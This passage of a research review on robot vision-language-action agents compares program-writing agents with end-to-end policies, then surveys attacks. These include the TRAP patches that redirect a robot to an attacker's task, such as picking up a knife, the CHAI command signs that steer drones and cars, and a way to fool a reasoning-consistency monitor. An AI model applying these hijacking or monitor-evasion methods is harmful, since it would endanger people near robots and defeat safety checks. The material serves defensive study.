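The agent's success rate drops only slightly when the tasks are changed. It keeps 93% of its ordinary success on LIBERO-PRO and 90% on LIBERO-Plus. π0.5 keeps about 87% on LIBERO-Plus but only about a third on LIBERO-PRO, even in the rerun that gave it the right instructions. So the program's advantage is large when objects swap positions or the task changes, and small under most visual changes.

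Even this comparison favours the program somewhat. During reinforcement learning, CaPtain was trained in scenes with widely varied layouts and random lighting, camera positions and materials, whereas the usual π0.5 learned LIBERO from demonstrations in nearly fixed scenes. Fan and colleagues say that the benchmarks' own perturbations never appeared in CaPtain's training, but training on such varied scenes prepares an agent for similar perturbations.

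A simulator checked whether each rollout had succeeded, a check that is unavailable to a robot in a real kitchen. When the agent must also recognise that it has finished, its success rate on the four LIBERO-PRO suites falls from 68.6% to 58.9%.

### Other explanations for the high scores

Performance depends heavily on the language model. ASPIRE scored 71.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 99% with Opus 5.5, although the second figure also includes the long tasks. Lu and colleagues report that stronger models find new strategies, such as knocking a book flat to push it under a shelf. Harness VLA scored ten points higher with Claude Opus 4.7 than with GPT-5.5, but the two planners also ran in different coding tools.

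Feedback and accumulated experience matter at least as much as writing programs. According to Li and colleagues, ASPIRE's detailed logs and its library of repairs together raised average success on LIBERO-PRO from 14% to 62%, and evolutionary search added another 10 points. The agent was already writing programs when it scored 14%. An end-to-end policy normally has no record of why an earlier rollout failed, so it gets none of this help.

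Retries can raise success without making any single attempt more robust. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the robot starts afresh until a judge accepts the result. If the judge accepts a real success with probability *a* and a failure with probability *b*, the final success rate is

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}.$$

Retrying until a perfect judge reported success would eventually complete every task, but real judges make mistakes. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 automatic failure detectors, the best of which had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures). If that detector is equally accurate on both, a robot that succeeds on 40% of attempts and retries until the detector reports success would complete 0.308/(0.308 + 0.138), or about 69%, of its tasks. This gain of 29 points requires no planning and is close to the 32 points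 that Harness VLA adds to its frozen VLA. However, the calculation assumes independent attempts and a clean restart, and Harness VLA has no restart during the test, so retries probably explain only part of its gain. In the AgenticRoboRL tests, a rollout could last 100 planner turns or two hours, which leaves plenty of time for retries.

It is harder to judge whether agents need practice on the tested tasks. The 9B planner trained on the LIBERO-PRO tasks themselves, with different starting layouts, and ASPIRE debugs each task before being evaluated on it. Without practice on the new tasks, and with only a library built from LIBERO-90, ASPIRE succeeded on 31% of a set of long LIBERO-PRO tasks, compared with 4% for earlier agents. But OpenRUA, an agent that runs on Claude Opus 5 without a VLA, averages 87.0% over all four suites. Fan and colleagues list it as using neither LIBERO demonstrations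 nor practice layouts, so a strong enough model can apparently do without the practice.

The agents also receive better information about the scene. ASPIRE uses depth and segmentation, and Harness VLA uses depth images to place its targets in space, while the usual VLAs on LIBERO get plain colour images. *CaP-X* warns that human-designed primitives make it hard to separate an agent's ability from its scaffolding. But good information isn't sufficient. Liu and colleagues also trained a 9B planner to write code in the CaP-X software and gave it simulator state that a real robot couldn't observe. Its success on three LIBERO-PRO suites rose from 2.7% to only 28.5%, compared with 81.3% for the planner that could call a VLA.

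Finally, the size of the advantage depends on which VLA serves as the baseline. These are the gaps to ASPIRE's 71.7% on three suites:

| Version of π0.5 | Success | ASPIRE's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Published score, with LIBERO-PRO's instruction flaw | 12.8% | 59 |
| Rerun with the right instructions | 38.8% | 33 |
| Version used in Harness VLA, alone | 56.2% | 16 |

The three versions also differ in training, and ASPIRE uses its own test layouts, so all the gaps are approximate. The 38.6-point improvement in Harness VLA's summary has the same problem. It matches the gap between Harness VLA and RATs, a program-writing agent that scored 43.8% on three suites. Harness VLA improves on its own frozen VLA by 32.4 points.

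### When a program is worth writing

Li and colleagues find that, in the studies they compare, programs do better than end-to-end policies when the structure of the task changes, and in several settings with long tasks or explicit constraints. They add that reports rarely include the cost, the variation between runs or how often the judge is wrong. In one analysis they cite, about a quarter of an agent's failed rollouts involved a success condition that the instruction either didn't mention or contradicted.

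When test conditions are unchanged, a written program raises the success rate little and may lower it. Harness VLA succeeds in 96.0% of standard LIBERO rollouts, compared with 95.3% for its VLA alone. CaPtain succeeds in 73.8% on the same benchmark, while recent VLAs succeed in 94% to 98%.

End-to-end policies also do better where movements are hard to express as separate steps. On RoboTwin's randomised two-armed tasks, CaPtain succeeded in 22.6% of 5,000 rollouts, compared with 46.0% for π0.5. The comparison is unfair to CaPtain because π0.5 had trained on demonstrations of all 50 tasks and CaPtain on none. But even on the tasks that need only one arm at a time, CaPtain succeeded less often, at 30.0% against 45.8%. It never fitted a nut onto a peg. It can't wipe a surface because its motion functions prevent the steady pressure that wiping requires, and more training wouldn't help unless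 someone changed those functions.

Written programs can also outperform trained models on tasks for which the programs have no local training data. On four SIMPLER tasks, CaPtain succeeded in 83.3% of 96 rollouts, compared with 57.1% for a π0.5 model trained on matching robot recordings.

There is little evidence from real robots so far. RoboFoundry, which calls π0.5 to carry out movements, assembled nesting dolls in seven of ten trials, compared with three of ten for π0.5 alone. With so few trials, the difference could be chance. Fan and colleagues show CaPtain completing two tasks on a real arm but give no success rate for these demonstrations.

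Writing a good program is also slow and expensive. Singh and Kanjilal point out that in ASPIRE's own comparison of language models, run on ten LIBERO-Goal tasks with changed positions and without evolutionary search, the two most successful models needed about an hour and 12 to 18 dollars per task. Their own policy, RageVLA, produces a chunk of actions in milliseconds, although it first had to be trained on its large set of generated trajectories.

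| System | Reported cost | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE, two best models | $12 to $18 | One reusable program for a task |
| OpenRUA | $8 to $22 | One rollout |
| Three other code agents | $0.18 to $0.24 | One rollout |
| CaPtain | $0.03 to $0.06, without perception services | One rollout |

If a program costs *C* to write and *c* to run, its cost over *N* rollouts is *C*/*N* + *c* per rollout. Writing a program for 15 dollars and using it 300 times adds five cents to each rollout, about as much as CaPtain's computing costs. A factory could easily use a program that often. In a home where someone asks for a new task every hour, most of the writing cost would recur with each task. CaPtain is cheap but slow, averaging seven minutes per LIBERO rollout on a shared graphics card.

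### An experiment that would isolate the symbolic layer

None of these studies compares a system that has a symbolic layer with an equally capable one that lacks it. Such a test could use the same planner and executor in two versions. In one, the planner would send the executor a readable call, such as "pick up the black bowl". In the other, it would send its continuous internal features, which the executor would learn to use from the same recordings. Both versions would need the same training, cameras, feedback, number of retries and time limit.

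Each version would then run with and without disturbances. If *s* is the success rate, the effect of the layer on robustness is

$$E = (s_{\text{symbol}} - s_{\text{features}})_{\text{changed}} - (s_{\text{symbol}} - s_{\text{features}})_{\text{unchanged}}.$$

A planner that is only better with words would raise both brackets equally and leave *E* at zero. With success rates around 70%, detecting a five-point effect with 80% power takes about 2,600 independent rollouts in each of the four conditions. The total, roughly 10,500, is about the size of one LIBERO-Plus run, so groups that already run that benchmark could also run this test.

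A third version should use the VLA alone, with the same retries and the same success check, to show how much of the gain comes from trying again. The researchers could also test the executor on calls they know to be right or wrong. This would measure both success rates in the break-even formula, which existing studies mostly leave readers to guess.

The disturbances should include new tasks and swapped objects, where the program's advantage has mainly appeared so far, as well as changes to the image. They should also include a printed adversarial patch. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus include no such patches, so the high scores of program-writing agents don't measure how well they withstand an attacker who targets the segmentation model or the planner's view of the scene.

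## An attack on the reasoning written between image and action

*TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked the readable intermediate step that three VLAs produce before they move. With a patch on the table, the robots carried out a task the attacker chose in about half of the simulated rollouts, although the user's instruction never changed. UADA and EDPA patches, by contrast, only make a robot fail at its task.

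### A path, a box and a sentence

MolmoAct outputs tokens that describe depth, then a trace of the path the robot's hand should take across the camera image, and finally the motion as discrete tokens, as OpenVLA does. GraspVLA, which only picks things up, outputs a box around the target object and a pose for the grasp. A flow-matching action expert uses both, along with the images and the instruction, to produce continuous motion. InstructVLA writes a subtask in words. The same network processes this text with the original inputs and produces a compact code for the action, which a flow-matching expert turns into motion.

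In all three models, the motion also depends directly on the image and the instruction, so false intermediate reasoning may have no effect. Huang and colleagues tested which input has more influence by giving each model the reasoning from one task and the instruction from another. GraspVLA completed the reasoning's task in 94.2% of rollouts and the instruction's task in none. Its instructions are all to pick up a named object, so a box around the object is enough to specify the task. MolmoAct completed the reasoning's task in 12.9% of rollouts and the instruction's in 16.3%. When the two agreed, it completed the task in 50.4%. InstructVLA's movements also resembled both tasks about equally.

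### Making the robot do a chosen task

Huang and colleagues then tested whether a patch aimed only at the intermediate can make the robot perform the attacker's task. They used five tasks per model, each pairing the user's request with something else the attacker wants, such as an orange and a can of cola. An optimiser adjusted the patch until the model tended to produce the intermediate that belongs to the attacker's task. The full attack aimed at the matching motion as well. For comparison, an action-only attack similar to TMA aimed at the motion alone. These are the shares of rollouts in which the robot completed the attacker's task:

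| Patch | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Action only | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Reasoning only | 49.5% | 4.0% | 69.0% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning and action | 48.1% | 33.7% | 75.8% | 52.5% |
| The same, with objects in new places | 48.0% | 31.6% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

A patch that targets only the intermediate reasoning therefore works on two of the three models. On MolmoAct, it works about as well as an ordinary request. With ordinary requests, the model completed only 50.4% of a larger set of tasks.

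InstructVLA is the exception. Under the reasoning-only attack, it wrote the attacker's subtask, but the arm kept repeating one movement and rarely finished anything. The earlier conflict test doesn't explain this, because MolmoAct and InstructVLA scored nearly the same on it.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the intermediate reasoning, because the patch is still in the image when the network computes the motion and can affect the motion directly. The weak results of the action-only attack apply only to models that reason first, so they don't show that a model without reasoning would be harder to hijack.

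### What limits the attack

The attacker has to know roughly what the user will ask for. When Huang and colleagues optimised one patch for many instructions at once, it rarely worked if the instruction named an object in the scene, succeeding 0.7% of the time on MolmoAct, 25% on InstructVLA and 6% on GraspVLA. These rates rose to 36%, 65% and 21% for instructions unrelated to the scene, such as a request for a box where there was none. Rewording a single instruction reduced the attack's success on one task only from 72% to 71% on MolmoAct, but from 67% to 25% on InstructVLA, perhaps because InstructVLA reasons in words.

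The attacker also needs the model's weights. Patches made on one version of MolmoAct succeeded 48% of the time on that version and 18% of the time on one trained differently. Between two versions of InstructVLA, the rate fell from 33% to 9%. Huang and colleagues didn't test transfer between different models.

In the real-robot trials, a Franka arm running GraspVLA was told to pick up a carrot, while the patch was designed to make it pick up a knife. With a 20 cm print lying flat on the table, the reasoning went wrong at least once in 13 of 15 trials, and the robot picked up the knife in five. With so few trials, the true rate of picking up the knife could be between about 15% and 58%. In a second set-up, the patch was a tablecloth with objects standing on it. The robot picked up the knife in 19 of 50 trials with one pattern and in 17 of 50 with another that looked more like an ordinary picture.

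Huang and colleagues report no real-world trials with a harmless print. This matters less here than for attacks that only cause failure, because there is no obvious reason why an unfamiliar cloth alone would send the robot to the knife. In simulation, random noise led GraspVLA to the attacker's object in only 0.3% of rollouts. The tablecloth still worked with objects on top of it, which is harder to reconcile with another simulated test, where covering a tenth of the patch at its centre stopped the attack on GraspVLA entirely. The cloth's larger size may explain the difference.

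### Whether actions follow the stated reasoning

A person who reads a robot's reasoning learns something useful only if the robot acts on it. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, measured this in DeepThinkVLA, which writes a short description of the scene and its next movement before every chunk of ten actions. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 rollouts on LIBERO-Goal for each combination:

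| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Generated from that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Correct, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

Inserting correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points that DeepThinkVLA had lost because of the wrong instruction, so its actions do depend on what it writes. They depend on it less than the researchers expected, since they had predicted that success with the inserted reasoning would be 5 to 15 points below normal and it was 38 points below. The inserted text also reached the model in a slightly different format, which may account for some of the shortfall.

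People with access to a policy's written reasoning can correct it as well as corrupt it. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such corrections raised another policy's success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. False reasoning did much less harm to DeepThinkVLA outside LIBERO-Goal, lowering success by 3 to 6 points on the other three suites, where the scene or the form of the task reveals more of the goal.

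Written reasoning can also be too vague to determine the action. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo, a driving model that writes a reason for each planned manoeuvre. In 84.3% of 1,181 clips, a language model given only this text correctly predicted whether the car would stop. Always predicting that the car would keep going would have been correct in 75.5%. In 36.9% of the clips, the same sentence also appeared with the opposite outcome. Feng and colleagues showed that changing the image can make the planned motion unsafe while the text stays the same word for word.

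### Checking the intermediate

TRAP's attacks make the robot's reasoning inconsistent with the user's request, so a defender can look for this mismatch. Huang and colleagues built a separate check for each kind of intermediate reasoning. For GraspVLA, an object detector finds the requested object, and the check compares the detector's box with the model's. For MolmoAct, the check tests whether the model's path fits the detected object. For InstructVLA, a small language model compares the subtask with the instruction.

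| Intermediate | Attacked reasoning rejected | Normal reasoning accepted | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 92.5% | 87.0% | 202 ms |
| Path | 87.4% | 77.0% | 114 ms |
| Sentence | 91.9% | 86.1% | 3 ms |

GPT-5 in the same role was better with sentences but not clearly better with boxes or paths.

If the check on boxes caught successful attacks as often as unsuccessful ones, the full attack's success on GraspVLA would fall from 75.8% to about 6% (0.758 × 0.075). However, the rate of false alarms is high. A check that wrongly rejects 13% of normal reasoning and runs ten times in a rollout would interrupt about three quarters of normal rollouts if its errors were independent. Huang and colleagues tested the checks only against patches that weren't designed to evade them. The object detector also uses camera images, so an attacker could try to fool it with the same patch.

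An attacker who knows about a check on a robot's written plan can defeat it. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested a check that compares DeepThinkVLA's plan with the instruction, mainly by matching object names. The check's score is the probability that it rates an attacked plan as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.996 when the attacker only swapped the object's name, but 0.493 when the attacker also put the right name back somewhere in the text, even though the robot's performance suffered just as much. In live runs, the check flagged 98.9% of rollouts under the first attack and 5.5% under the second, slightly below its false-alarm rate of 6.3%.

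The same check scored only 0.46 to 0.69 when the researchers disturbed the image instead of the text. Disturbing the image can ruin the movement while the plan still names the right object, so the check has no mismatch to detect.

Trinh and colleagues also combined this check with a monitor for unusual actions and report that no combination raised the success rate above that of the undefended robot. They acknowledge that this follows from their scoring, because the guard only stops the robot and a stopped rollout can't count as a success. Counting the harmful movements it prevented would measure its value better.

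*Do What You Say* (2025) checks whether the outcome of the robot's actions matches its written plan while the robot works, and calls a mismatch a "faithfulness gap". This check would miss a successful TRAP attack, because the robot does exactly what its hijacked reasoning describes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) accordingly argues that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary but not sufficient, and checks every step from the observation onwards.

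The results suggest a trade-off in how closely a robot's actions should depend on a symbolic layer. GraspVLA depends most on its intermediate and was the easiest of the three to hijack, because a few false numbers redirect the whole task. The same dependence makes the intermediate worth checking, since a correct box nearly guarantees that the robot will reach for the right object. DeepThinkVLA's actions depend less on its intermediate, so a false one does less damage, but a correct one is a less reliable guide to what the robot will do.

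### Signs that a robot can read

If a model can read, an attacker may not need an optimised pattern. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with short written commands in view of three systems that use a vision-language model to make decisions. One chooses a roof for a drone's emergency landing, DriveLM decides what a car should do next, and CloudTrack helps a drone find a particular vehicle. All three put their decision into words before any movement, so a sign can change the decision without affecting the motor control.

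Burbano and colleagues ran each system with GPT-4o and with the smaller open model InternVL2.5. They used an automatic search to choose the words and colours, with access only to the model's answers and knowledge of the system's prompt. These are the shares of new images, not used in the search, for which the model gave the attacker's answer:

| System | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
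|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| DriveLM | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

In a flight simulator, the drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

The physical test used printed signs in front of a small robotic car whose path was blocked by another vehicle. GPT-4o ordered the car to drive on in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with one beside it. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. These rates measure the models' decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not actual collisions. A sign with harmless text would have been a better control than no sign, but the effect on GPT-4o is still too large and too specific to be explained by the presence of an unfamiliar object.

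In one example, GPT-4o's answer included the risk that the car might hit something, but still chose to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. Checking the decision against the hazards already listed in the answer might catch such errors, though Burbano and colleagues tested no defences.

Signs and optimised patches exploit different weaknesses. TRAP's patches depend on the details of one network and lose most of their effect on another version of it. A sign works through its meaning, and signs designed for GPT-4o worked as well on new images as on those used in the search. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. Models may become more vulnerable to signs as they get better at reading. Burbano and colleagues attribute the higher attack success rates against GPT-4o on new images to its better text recognition, but a comparison of two models,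 both from 2024, can't establish a trend.

Bystanders can read the signs too, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. A robot could ignore all text in the scene, but then it would miss legitimate signs, such as those that road workers hold up. It is unclear how far the results apply to VLAs that output motion directly. CHAI tested large general models that answer in words, while most VLAs have small backbones retrained on robot data. That training may have weakened their ability to read.

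### The missing comparisons

None of these studies runs the same attack on two otherwise identical models, one with an intermediate and one without. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* comes closest. It attacks three policies in LIBERO: OpenVLA-OFT, which has no reasoning step; DeepThinkVLA, which reasons in text; and RD-VLA, which repeats an internal computation that people can't read.

| Disturbance of the image | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
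|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Strong random noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| One-step white-box attack | 83.5% | 55.8% | – |
| Ten-step white-box attack | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

DeepThinkVLA does better than OpenVLA-OFT under the ten-step attack and worse under the one-step attack. DeepThinkVLA has about 3 billion parameters, OpenVLA-OFT about 7 billion and RD-VLA about 0.5 billion, and their training also differs, so the table can't show what the reasoning contributes. Switching off DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning changed its success rate under random noise by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. The researchers report this comparison only for noise, which has no target, and not for an attack meant to impose a task.

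The matched comparison suggested for program-writing agents would also work here if the attacker had the same computing budget against each version and the score were how often the robot completes the attacker's task. Another run with the reasoning switched off would separate the effect of writing out reasoning from the effect of training on it.

Symbolic planners need a different test because a classical planner never processes the image. If a patch makes the perception system report the carrot where the knife is, a planner told to pick up the carrot will produce a valid plan that picks up the knife. A second camera may not catch the error, since it may see the same patch. Depth, contact force and the opening of the gripper are harder to fake with a printed pattern, and NS-VLA already uses the gripper to confirm that it's holding something. None of these studies has attacked a planner whose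 symbols must agree with such a sensor's readings before the arm moves.
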